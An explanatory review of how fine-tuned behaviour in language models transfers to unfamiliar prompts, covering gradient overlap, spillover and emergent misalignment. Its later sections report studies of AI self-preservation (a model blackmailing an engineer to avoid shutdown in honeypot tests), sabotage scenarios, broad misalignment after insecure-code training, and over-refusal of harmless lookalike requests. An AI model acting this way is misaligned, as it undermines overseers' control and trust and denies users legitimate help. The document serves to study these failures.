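# How Far Fine-Tuned Behaviour Carries Over to Unfamiliar Prompts

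## What fine-tuning teaches and what counts as an unfamiliar prompt

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a reliable assistant, since it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data, which developers use to teach the model consistent habits, such as declining certain requests or admitting uncertainty. This data covers only a small fraction of what people will later type. On other prompts, the trained behaviour may appear fully, weakly or not at all, and training on a narrow task occasionally changes how a model behaves on subjects that are absent from the data.

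Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it does not know something, and fine-tunes it on a few thousand medical chats in which the answers do that. The model then gets a reworded medical question, a question about tenancy law, a request to fix some code, and finally several hours of autonomous work reconciling a company's invoices, with nobody reading each step. The question is whether it still admits uncertainty in each case.

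### The two training objectives

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer supplies the answers. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^*$ is the reference answer to it, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such pairs. $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the reference answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. The negative logarithm is a penalty that is zero when the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1, about 0.69 at one half, and 4.6 at one in a hundred. The penalty for an answer is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, the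 small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Training therefore works to make every word of the reference answer more likely, including the phrase "I may be wrong about this" as well as the dosage.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the model's own answers. The developer supplies a score, and training maximises its average:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

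The model itself now produces the answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer. In the medical case, a grader might give a reward of 1 to an answer whose stated doubt fits the facts and 0 to any other. Lin and colleagues use a common variant, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

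Training with either objective can adjust all of the weights or only a small add-on. The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a substitute for retraining a whole network that takes less compute. Training keeps the original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of about 4,096 for each side of the weight matrix and 8 for the inner dimension of the product. That makes 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers in place of nearly 17 million.

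Much of the research on transfer uses LoRA, so its findings might not hold for full fine-tuning if adapters generalise differently. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice on one topic and tracked how steeply unsafe advice on other topics rose with it. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes under LoRA and under full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 across five other topics. This suggests that the two methods generalise similarly, but the comparison covers only one model and one behaviour.

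### Dispositions, transfer and spillover

Admitting uncertainty is a propensity rather than a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference mathematically. In its model, the chance of success on a task only rises as a capability grows, whereas for a propensity it is high within an ideal band and falls on both sides. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but a reckless system takes the third and an over-cautious one takes the first, though both may be able to calculate the expected values.

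One of the four propensities they measure, ultracrepidarianism, is very close to the medical example. It is the tendency to pronounce on things one does not know. Excessive reserve is at the other end of the scale, so a model that professes doubt about everything also falls outside the acceptable range. If a model's willingness to admit doubt seems not to carry over to code, it may lack that disposition there, or it may be unable to tell that its code is wrong.

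Transfer occurs when a model shows the trained disposition on prompts outside the training distribution, meaning the kinds of prompts and answers from which the fine-tuning data came. Mukherjee and colleagues measure it by sampling answers to prompts from a new topic, having another language model judge each answer, and reporting the fraction that shows the trained behaviour.

Spillover is a change in a disposition other than the one fine-tuning targeted. The medical model shows transfer if it also starts to admit doubt about tenancy law, and spillover if it starts to refuse more requests or flatter its users. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover across 24 traits in three models. They raised one trait at a time, by fine-tuning or by prompting, and scored all the others before and after. The average shift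 in the other traits was about a quarter of the shift in the targeted one (median ratio 0.27). A developer would not guess some of the links. For instance, SFT on cooperative answers made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The line between transfer and spillover is not always sharp. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are intrinsically related, and that sample answers written to show one trait carry cues about several. Emergent misalignment, in which harmful examples from one narrow subject lead to harmful behaviour across many, can look like transfer if the trained trait is called "be harmful", or like spillover if it is called "write insecure code".

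### The ways a prompt can be unfamiliar

Researchers usually say that a prompt outside the training distribution comes from a new "domain", but *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) notes that the word has no clear and consistent definition and may refer to topic, style, genre, syntax, register or medium. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, sorts the work into six types, including generalisation across domains, across tasks and across languages. No single scale measures all of these differences, so a claim about how far a prompt is from the training data is meaningful only if it specifies the kind of difference.

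The paraphrased medical question changes only the wording, which is often a small step. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) fine-tuned small models to classify film reviews as positive or negative with one prompt template, then tested them with two others. Accuracy differed between templates when the models were only prompted, but the gap disappeared after fine-tuning. However, classifying reviews is a capability, and a fairly easy one.

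The tenancy question changes the topic. The closest match in the literature is *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), which fine-tuned two models to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The training questions were academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia, and the test questions covered medical cases, legal reasoning and common misconceptions. The models' confidence became a better guide to their correctness on the new subjects, though it improved less than on the old ones. Their accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from greater knowledge. A medical question in French would be a different kind of change, because the topic would stay the same while nearly every word would be new.

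In the same study, training carried over less well to new formats than to new topics. Besides asking the models for numerical confidence, Steyvers and colleagues showed them two questions at once and asked which one they were more likely to get right. A system with a single internal sense of its own reliability ought to manage both tasks, but training on either one did not improve performance on the other.

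A prompt can also be unfamiliar because it is harder than the training examples. Lin and colleagues trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using a 6×6 grid and one box. Models trained on answers without worked reasoning did markedly worse on larger grids or with two boxes. This result concerns reasoning, and a disposition need not weaken in the same way, but the medical model could well admit doubt about simple prescriptions and then answer with unwarranted confidence on a case with five interacting drugs.

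When a model moves from chat to tool use, its output can include actions that software carries out, not just text. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of the same harmful requests, with and without tools such as one for wire transfers. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were present. The lowest rate was partly due to that model rarely calling tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

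Those were off-the-shelf models, and the details of their refusal training are not public. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested the question more directly by fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and counting how often they still called a web-retrieval tool for such requests. Harmful calls became rarer but did not stop in three of the combinations of model and training recipe that kept using the tool for harmless requests. Each combination had only one training run, so the exact sizes of the reductions deserve little weight.

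The last dimension is the role that the developer or user assigns to the model, on which there is little direct evidence. Gupta and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and found that the gap between chat and tools changed. For Gemma 3 27B, the gap fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3% under one with safety reminders. For Mistral 7B, a prompt encouraging tool use raised it from 25% to 49%. Safety reminders are not quite a role, but the result shows that a few sentences before the request can count as distance from the fine-tuning prompts.

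Real prompts usually differ from the fine-tuning data in more than one way. The coding request changes both topic and format. The invoice task changes topic, format, difficulty, role and the use of tools. If the medical model stops expressing uncertainty on that task, the failure alone isn't enough to determine which change caused it.

### One training set, several rules

Both objectives are averages over prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so neither contains a term for any other prompt. Two models that behave identically on the medical chats have the same loss, even if they behave very differently on tenancy law. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that performance outside the training distribution is underspecified by definition, because the objective uses only examples from inside it.

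At least three rules fit the medical chats: "admit uncertainty", "admit uncertainty about medicine" and "use hedging phrases". If every chat in the set is about something the model does not know, all three predict the training answers equally well, but they predict different answers to some prompts outside the set.

| Situation | "Admit uncertainty" | "Admit uncertainty about medicine" | "Use hedging phrases" |
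|---|---|---|---|
| New medical question, model unsure | Admits it | Admits it | Hedges |
| Medical question, model sure | Answers plainly | Answers plainly | Hedges anyway |
| Legal question, model unsure | Admits it | Answers plainly | Hedges |
| Invoice task, model unsure of a step | Flags the step or stops | Carries on | Carries on, in cautious language |

The third rule is realistic, because models' hedging already fails to match their actual uncertainty in practice. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that models often give conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and that any hedges in those answers tend not to reflect the variation.

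Testing on new medical chats of the same sort does not help, since all three rules pass. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines this problem, calling a training procedure underspecified when many different settings of the weights reach equivalent scores on held-out data (examples of the trained kind that the developer kept out of training). Data on which the rules produce different responses does help. Confident answers to easy medical questions would penalise indiscriminate hedging, but only non-medical examples would penalise the rule about medicine.

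Lin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the Sokoban puzzle had learned the wrong rule. Every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new prompts asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the success rate fell to almost zero. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old names, the rate returned to nearly its level on the training task, so the models could still solve the puzzle. They had learned to say "up", "down", "left" or "right" instead of using the commands in the prompt, and both rules gave the same answers on the training set. The models had not simply memorised particular puzzles, since they could also solve new ones.

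### A transfer ratio

To compare one kind of unfamiliar prompt with another, it helps to express transfer as a fraction of what the training achieved on its own ground:

$$T = \frac{\text{rate on new prompts after training} - \text{rate on new prompts before}}{\text{rate on held-out prompts after training} - \text{rate on held-out prompts before}}$$

"Before" refers to the same model without this fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medical model expressed doubt on 10% of the held-out medical questions it got wrong before fine-tuning and on 70% after. On legal questions it got wrong, the rate rose from 12% to 42%. Then $T = (42-12)/(70-10) = 0.5$, so half of the effect carried over. Dividing 42 by 70 would give 0.6, but that figure includes doubts the model already expressed before fine-tuning. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, a ratio above 1 means a larger change on the new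 prompts than on the trained kind, and a negative ratio means that the behaviour changed in the opposite direction on the new prompts. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio for capabilities, dividing the gain on other tasks by the gain on mathematics.

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on all three question sets, then tested it on held-out questions from those sets and on three new sets. The chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one rose by an average of 0.17 on the held-out questions and 0.05 on the new sets, a ratio of 0.3. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell by an average of 0.53 on the held-out questions and 0.03 on the new sets, a ratio of about 0.06. The model and training are the same for both ratios. Much of the difference probably comes from the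 starting points, because the untrained model was far worse calibrated on the training sets (an average error of 0.59) than on the new ones (0.22) and so had much more room to improve on the training sets. On the misconceptions test, its calibration got worse after training.

So a transfer ratio applies only to a particular measure and needs to be reported with its starting rates. It is also unstable when training barely changes the targeted behaviour, because the denominator is then close to zero. Hunter and colleagues dropped 24 of 240 runs from their spillover analysis because the targeted trait had hardly moved. Subtracting the untrained model's rate does not remove drift, the part of a change that occurs whatever the fine-tuning targets. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers meant to teach nothing in particular, several traits still shifted. Comparison with a second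 model, fine-tuned on neutral medical chats, would show how much of the 30-point rise on legal questions came from training the first model to admit doubt.

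## Why a trained behaviour weakens as prompts grow less familiar

A model answers every prompt with the same weights, so training it to express uncertainty when answering medical questions usually also changes its answers about tenancy law or code, whether or not the developer wanted that. How much those answers change depends on how similarly the model uses its weights for the two kinds of prompt. A short calculation makes this precise and shows how a behaviour can seem absent on unfamiliar prompts even though training has moved the model some way towards it.

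### Transfer as gradient overlap

Suppose that an answer either shows the behaviour or does not, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model shows it on prompt $x$. Probabilities are awkward to add to, because they cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the calculation uses log-odds:

$$s(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about 4.6 at 99%.

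In SFT, the reference answer to a training prompt $x_i$ shows the behaviour, and the penalty is $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is short for $p(x_i)$. Raising $s(x_i)$ a little lowers this penalty at a rate of $1-p_i$. The gradient $\nabla s(x_i)$ is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast $s(x_i)$ rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore changes the weights in one step by

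$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla s(x_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. If the step is small, the log-odds on any other prompt $x'$ change by roughly the inner product of that prompt's own gradient with the step:

$$\Delta s(x') \approx \eta \sum_i (1-p_i)\,\big\langle \nabla s(x'),\, \nabla s(x_i)\big\rangle$$

The gradient overlap between two prompts is the inner product of their gradients, calculated by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. It is large and positive if the same weight changes encourage the behaviour on both prompts, zero if the changes that matter for one make no difference to the other, and negative if encouraging the behaviour on one discourages it on the other. To a first approximation, the gradient overlap determines how much of the training carries over to a new prompt.

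The factor $1-p_i$ shrinks as training succeeds. It is 0.99 when the model shows the behaviour 1% of the time, 0.2 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. Once the model has nearly mastered the training prompts, further training on them has little effect on its behaviour on other prompts. In the simplest form of RL, with a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the factor becomes $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the overlap term stays the same. This factor is also tiny at the start of training if the behaviour is rare, because the model seldom produces an answer that earns the reward.

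Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed this kind of analysis for language models. They suggested that it could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the general formula for an answer $y$ that is one token long:

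$$\Delta \log \pi(y\mid x') = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)+\mathcal{O}\!\left(\eta^2\lVert\nabla_\theta z(x)\rVert^2\right)$$

The list $z$ contains the raw score the network assigns to each token in its vocabulary. $\mathcal{G}$ measures how far the model's output on the training prompt is from the reference answer, so it plays the same role as $1-p_i$. $\mathcal{K}$ is the overlap, now a table covering every pair of tokens, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The last term is the approximation error, which grows with the square of the learning rate.

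Training on one prompt does not change the model's behaviour on another if the overlap between them is zero. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which concerns reasoning tasks, points out that zero overlap is rare in language models because all examples share the same parameters. Experiments are needed to show whether prompts that people find similar also have high overlap. *TraPO* (2025), also on reasoning, assumes that similar questions have aligned gradients.

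### The same overlap from different starting points

The formula adds to log-odds, but evaluations report percentages, so the conversion between them matters. As an invented example, suppose a behaviour starts at 1% and training adds 6 to its log-odds on the trained kind of prompt. The log-odds go from −4.6 to 1.4, which is a rate of 80%. The relative overlap of a new prompt is the fraction of those 6 points that the behaviour gains on that prompt.

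| Prompt | Rate before | Relative overlap | Log-odds added | Rate after | Transfer ratio $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained kind | 1% | 1 | 6.0 | 80% | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1% | 0.8 | 4.8 | 55% | 0.68 |
| Distant prompt | 1% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Distant prompt, common behaviour | 27% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 69% | 0.53 |

The distant prompt that starts at 1% receives almost a third of the training, yet its rate rises by only 5 percentage points. An evaluator who asked the model 20 such questions might see the behaviour once and conclude that nothing had carried over. If the behaviour had started at 27%, the same 1.8-point increase in log-odds would have raised its rate by 42 percentage points. The difference arises because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is nearly flat around −4.6 and steepest around 0.

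A low transfer ratio can mean that little of the training reached the new prompts, or that the behaviour started out very rare on them. More varied training data might help with the first problem by raising the overlap, but a rare behaviour needs a better starting point or a much stronger push. More training on the same prompts is an inefficient way to provide that push. To bring the distant prompt from 1% to 50%, training would have to add about 15 points of log-odds on the trained prompts, which would put them above 99.99%, and $1-p_i$ would be close to zero long before then.

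Calculating the relative overlap requires only the rates before and after training. In the earlier medical example, the log-odds rose by 3.0 on held-out medical questions and by 1.7 on legal ones, a relative overlap of 0.55. The transfer ratio in percentage points was similar, at 0.5, because the starting rates were close.

### Overlap and the spread of refusals

Lu and colleagues measured gradient overlap in models trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful prompts but also began to refuse harmless ones that resembled them, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 95% of harmful test prompts but complied with only 34% of the harmless lookalikes in the OR-Bench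 test set.

The formula predicts this if harmful prompts and their lookalikes have high overlap, which they did throughout training. Refusal also spread to unrelated prompts. In the early and middle phases of training, the smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary request reached about 10%.

This correlation could have other causes, but an intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers left the refusal training unchanged but added a stage before it that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and lookalikes. The overlap between the two kinds of prompt dropped substantially. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. For Llama-3-8B, compliance rose from 59% to 85% and safety fell from 93% to 91%. Adding lookalikes to the refusal data instead had a smaller effect, raising compliance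 to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and leaving it at 59% for Llama-3-8B.

A lower starting rate of refusal probably doesn't explain the improvement. During refusal training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing rose sharply for harmful, lookalike and ordinary prompts. With the extra stage, it rose only for harmful ones. The overlap measurements are less reliable than the behavioural ones because they use only 25 prompts of each kind, and the lookalikes come from the same set used for training in the extra stage, whereas OR-Bench contains different prompts.

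Lookalikes overlapped more with ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts did with one another, so greater overlap does not necessarily mean closer resemblance. Lu and colleagues suggest that the higher overlap may be a flaw left by pretraining, but they do not have a full explanation.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula describes one small step, but the worked example adds up many steps as if the gradients never changed, which is strictly true only of a linear model. In a neural network, each step changes the weights and therefore the gradients, so their overlap may change during training.

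The proof that overlap stays constant comes from neural tangent kernel theory and assumes infinitely wide networks, random initial weights and infinitesimally small training steps. Fine-tuned language models meet none of these conditions, but the approximation sometimes holds anyway. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks and found that it often held when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the kernel as constant and uses its properties to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. In the refusal experiments of Lu and colleagues, which used LoRA, overlap stayed fairly stable throughout training.

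The approximation can also fail within a single step. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) examines models that combine images and text and adapt to each new input as they receive it. In these models, the kernel nearly tripled over one step of the size the method actually uses. This isn't language-model fine-tuning, but it shows that the approximation depends on the step size and needs checking in each setting.

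Treating a behaviour as present or absent is another simplification. It suits refusal because the first token of an answer largely settles whether the model will refuse, so Lu and colleagues analyse only that token. Flattery or unwarranted confidence may only appear several sentences in, when the answer depends on everything the model has already written. Probability can also move between answers in ways that a yes-or-no model leaves out. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If training runs for too long, even the preferred answers become less likely.

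The first-order account is therefore best used to explain why transfer is partial and uneven. Its numerical predictions are reliable only to the extent that overlap stays constant.

### A lower bound on spillover

If overlap makes training spread, a developer who wants a narrow change might try to keep the update small. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that a small update does not always prevent spillover, which they define as any change in a model's outputs on some chosen population of other inputs. This definition includes transfer as well as changes in untargeted dispositions.

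Their argument begins with the directions in which training can move the weights. Each training example contributes a gradient, and each step is a weighted sum of these gradients. In a short run on a few examples, the weights therefore move almost entirely within the space that the gradients span, which the authors call the fine-tuning tangent space. It is a tiny part of the space of all possible changes to the weights. The theory's measure of overlap, $\gamma$, is given by

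$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert J_x v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $v$ ranges over the nonzero directions in the tangent space, and $J_x v$ is the first-order change in the output on input $x$ when the weights move by $v$. The average is over the population of other inputs. If $\gamma$ is well above zero, every direction open to training disturbs the outputs on that population.

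Training must also move the weights some minimum distance. Let $r_0$ be the list of errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the fastest rate at which moving the weights can change the outputs on those examples. Correcting the errors then takes a movement of at least about $\lVert r_0\rVert/2\sigma_{\max}$. Nearly all of that movement lies in the tangent space, and each unit of it changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma$ on average. Allowing for curvature, the result is

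$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ and $f_{\hat\theta}$ are the model before and after fine-tuning and $c$ is a constant. (The paper includes a scaling factor for the outputs, set here to 1.)

A model with two weights and output $\theta_1 x_1+\theta_2 x_2$ shows how training on one input affects others. Suppose gradient descent on the input (1, 0) raises the output there by 1. It does so by raising $\theta_1$ by 1 and leaving $\theta_2$ unchanged. The output then stays the same on (0, 1) and rises by 0.3 on (0.3, 0.95). It rises by 3 on (3, 9.5), even though that input is much further from the training input, because the size of the change depends on how strongly the output at that input depends on $\theta_1$.

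Awasthi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with linear models and a small network containing one attention layer. They pretrained each model on two populations of artificial data, fine-tuned it on a few relabelled examples from one population, and measured the resulting change on the other (the spillover). Spillover rose as the two populations shared more directions. It also rose when the researchers gave the second population a wider spread, which placed its members further from the training examples. Penalising changes to the weights made those changes smaller, but spillover was still large when the populations shared many directions.

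Part of the result on distance follows from the set-up, since larger inputs produce larger changes in output in a linear model. The result rules out plain geometric distance as a general predictor of spillover, but it is not evidence that the answer to a question about tenancy law would change more than the answer to a paraphrased medical question.

The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. It assumes a squared-error loss, small initial errors, a smooth model and far fewer training examples than weights. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, because $\gamma$ is then a minimum over a larger set of directions. The theorem gives a lower bound on the size of the change but not its direction, so the bound alone is not enough to predict that a model will become more honest elsewhere. A $\gamma$ of zero also would not guarantee that the other outputs stay fixed. Confirming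 the mechanism in the fine-tuning of real language models needs a more detailed empirical study, according to the paper.

### Distance in meaning

Developers rarely compute gradient overlap, so they use similarity of meaning as a rough substitute. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests this substitute with political opinions. The researchers fine-tuned models on multi-turn conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs, then tested them with direct political questions, broader questions about worldview and a separate task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift weakened as the prompts moved further in meaning from the training conversations, but the training still influenced behaviour on the bias task.

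Falling overlap would produce this gradual decline, but differences in baseline could too. If the untrained model already gave lopsided answers to worldview questions, its log-odds there would start far from zero, and the same shift in log-odds would change the percentages less. The effect on the bias task is harder to attribute to baseline alone, because a baseline affects how visible a shift is but doesn't cause one. However, fine-tuning on any conversations, political or not, could cause some drift. The clearest sign that the political content caused the shift would be liberal and conservative training moving the bias score in opposite directions.

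A trained behaviour does not always weaken as prompts grow less familiar. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found that training GPT-4.1 on slanted economics questions and answers shifted its views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. One possible reason is that the model uses some of the same internal components for different political subjects. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues report "general political neurons", units inside the network that control its stance on several political topics. If training on one topic adjusts those units, it could also shift the model's stance on the others, even though the questions have few words in common.

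The workshop paper also tested synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated texts instead of conversations. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but did not change the sentiment of answers to tangential questions or behaviour on downstream tasks. The researchers infer that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs taught as facts. But the two experiments differed in subject as well as format, and an opinion about overdiagnosis may have less bearing on other tasks than a whole political outlook does.

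### Falling back on the pretraining prior

The model's log-odds after training are its starting log-odds plus whatever training adds. Where overlap is close to zero, training adds nothing, and the model behaves as it would have without the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning was safety training, the model's behaviour largely reflects the pretraining prior, which is how it would continue the text after its original training alone. Researchers call this reversion, although the fine-tuning never changed the model's behaviour on such prompts.

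The prior from pretraining can favour harmful behaviour. Pretraining text includes a great deal of science fiction, and a prompt that reads like the opening of a story about a dangerous AI may lead the model to continue it as one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this largely explains why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes acted unethically in honeypot evaluations, which are fictional scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, a model facing shutdown could blackmail an engineer to prevent it.

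The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have been a side effect of other training, or safety training might not have covered these situations, so the model behaved according to its prior. The third fits Claude 4's training. Nearly all of its harmlessness training was ordinary chat without tools, while the honeypots were agentic, with the model acting through tools and nobody directing each step. According to Kutasov and colleagues, chat data had been sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat.

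Kutasov and colleagues tested this explanation on Claude Sonnet 4, using variants of a scenario about sabotaging cancer research that differed only in whether the AI was called Claude or one of several randomly chosen names. The model misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, though its rate under the name Claude was still quite high. They take this to mean that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that a different name made the model less likely to act as that character. The topic, tools and difficulty of the task stayed the same, so changing even a single word can make a prompt less familiar in a way that affects behaviour.

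The experiment does not show whether the name changed the overlap or the baseline. Safety training may have affected prompts about Claude more strongly than prompts about an AI with another name. Or Claude's name may already have been associated with better behaviour in the pretraining text, so that the gap existed before safety training. Running the same scenarios on the model before its safety training would distinguish the two. If the gap was already there and safety training shifted both sets of log-odds by the same amount, the baseline would explain the whole gap.

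Another of their experiments acts on the baseline more directly. Training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before generic chat data significantly reduced misalignment in the honeypots, compared with training on the chat data alone. Both models were trained on the same chat data, so a shift in the prior could explain the improvement even if the chat data's effect reached no further. In the invented example, this is like raising the starting rate from 1% to 27%, so that the same push brings it to 69% instead of 6%. The comparison model had no extra training in place of the stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of more training.

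The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues note that alignment kept improving during RL, which would be surprising if RL were the source of the problem. But that run used a smaller model and only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills contributed.

Chat training may affect agentic prompts as strongly as chat prompts and still leave a gap in behaviour between them. Before training, unethical shortcuts may be much more likely in a dramatic scenario with tools than in a chat, so an equally strong effect would leave more of them. The gap between chat and tool use in *Behavior Beyond Text* is ambiguous for the same reason. Comparing the two settings after training cannot show which explanation is right, because the starting rates are missing.

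Even training directly on agentic scenarios does not fully prevent a behaviour from weakening on unfamiliar prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots, though the two models also differ in other ways. Training on a small set of chats in which the model advised users on their ethical dilemmas greatly reduced misalignment in the agentic honeypots. Those chats contained no agentic tasks, and their format was much further from the evaluation than that of the synthetic honeypots.

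## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Like the chats about ethical dilemmas, other training data has had effects far beyond its own subject and format. Researchers have fine-tuned models on flawed code, old bird names and economics answers, and each time the models behaved differently on subjects that were not in the data.

### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code without mentioning security, and the answer contained only code with a security flaw and no warning. After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks, while the original model rarely did.

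The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. These answers included illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They chose the eight questions themselves, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

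To test whether fine-tuning on thousands of coding tasks would disturb a model regardless of what the code was like, the researchers trained a model in much the same way on secure code. It did not develop the same misalignment. They also compared the insecure-code models with jailbreak-tuned models, which had learned to comply with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions, so emergent misalignment is not simply a loss of refusal training.

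A further control used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. The researchers hypothesise that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, because giving someone unsafe code looks malicious when they have not asked for it but not when they need it for a class.

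The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model. It was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that misalignment rose with size across 12 models, with a correlation of 0.67 after fine-tuning on code and 0.90 after fine-tuning on medical data. Models above 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned, while those below 70 billion did not. Other studies have found misalignment in smaller models. Betley and colleagues saw it in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, and they cite work by Turner and others that produced it in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion. Turner's group trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and saw misalignment rates of up to 40%.

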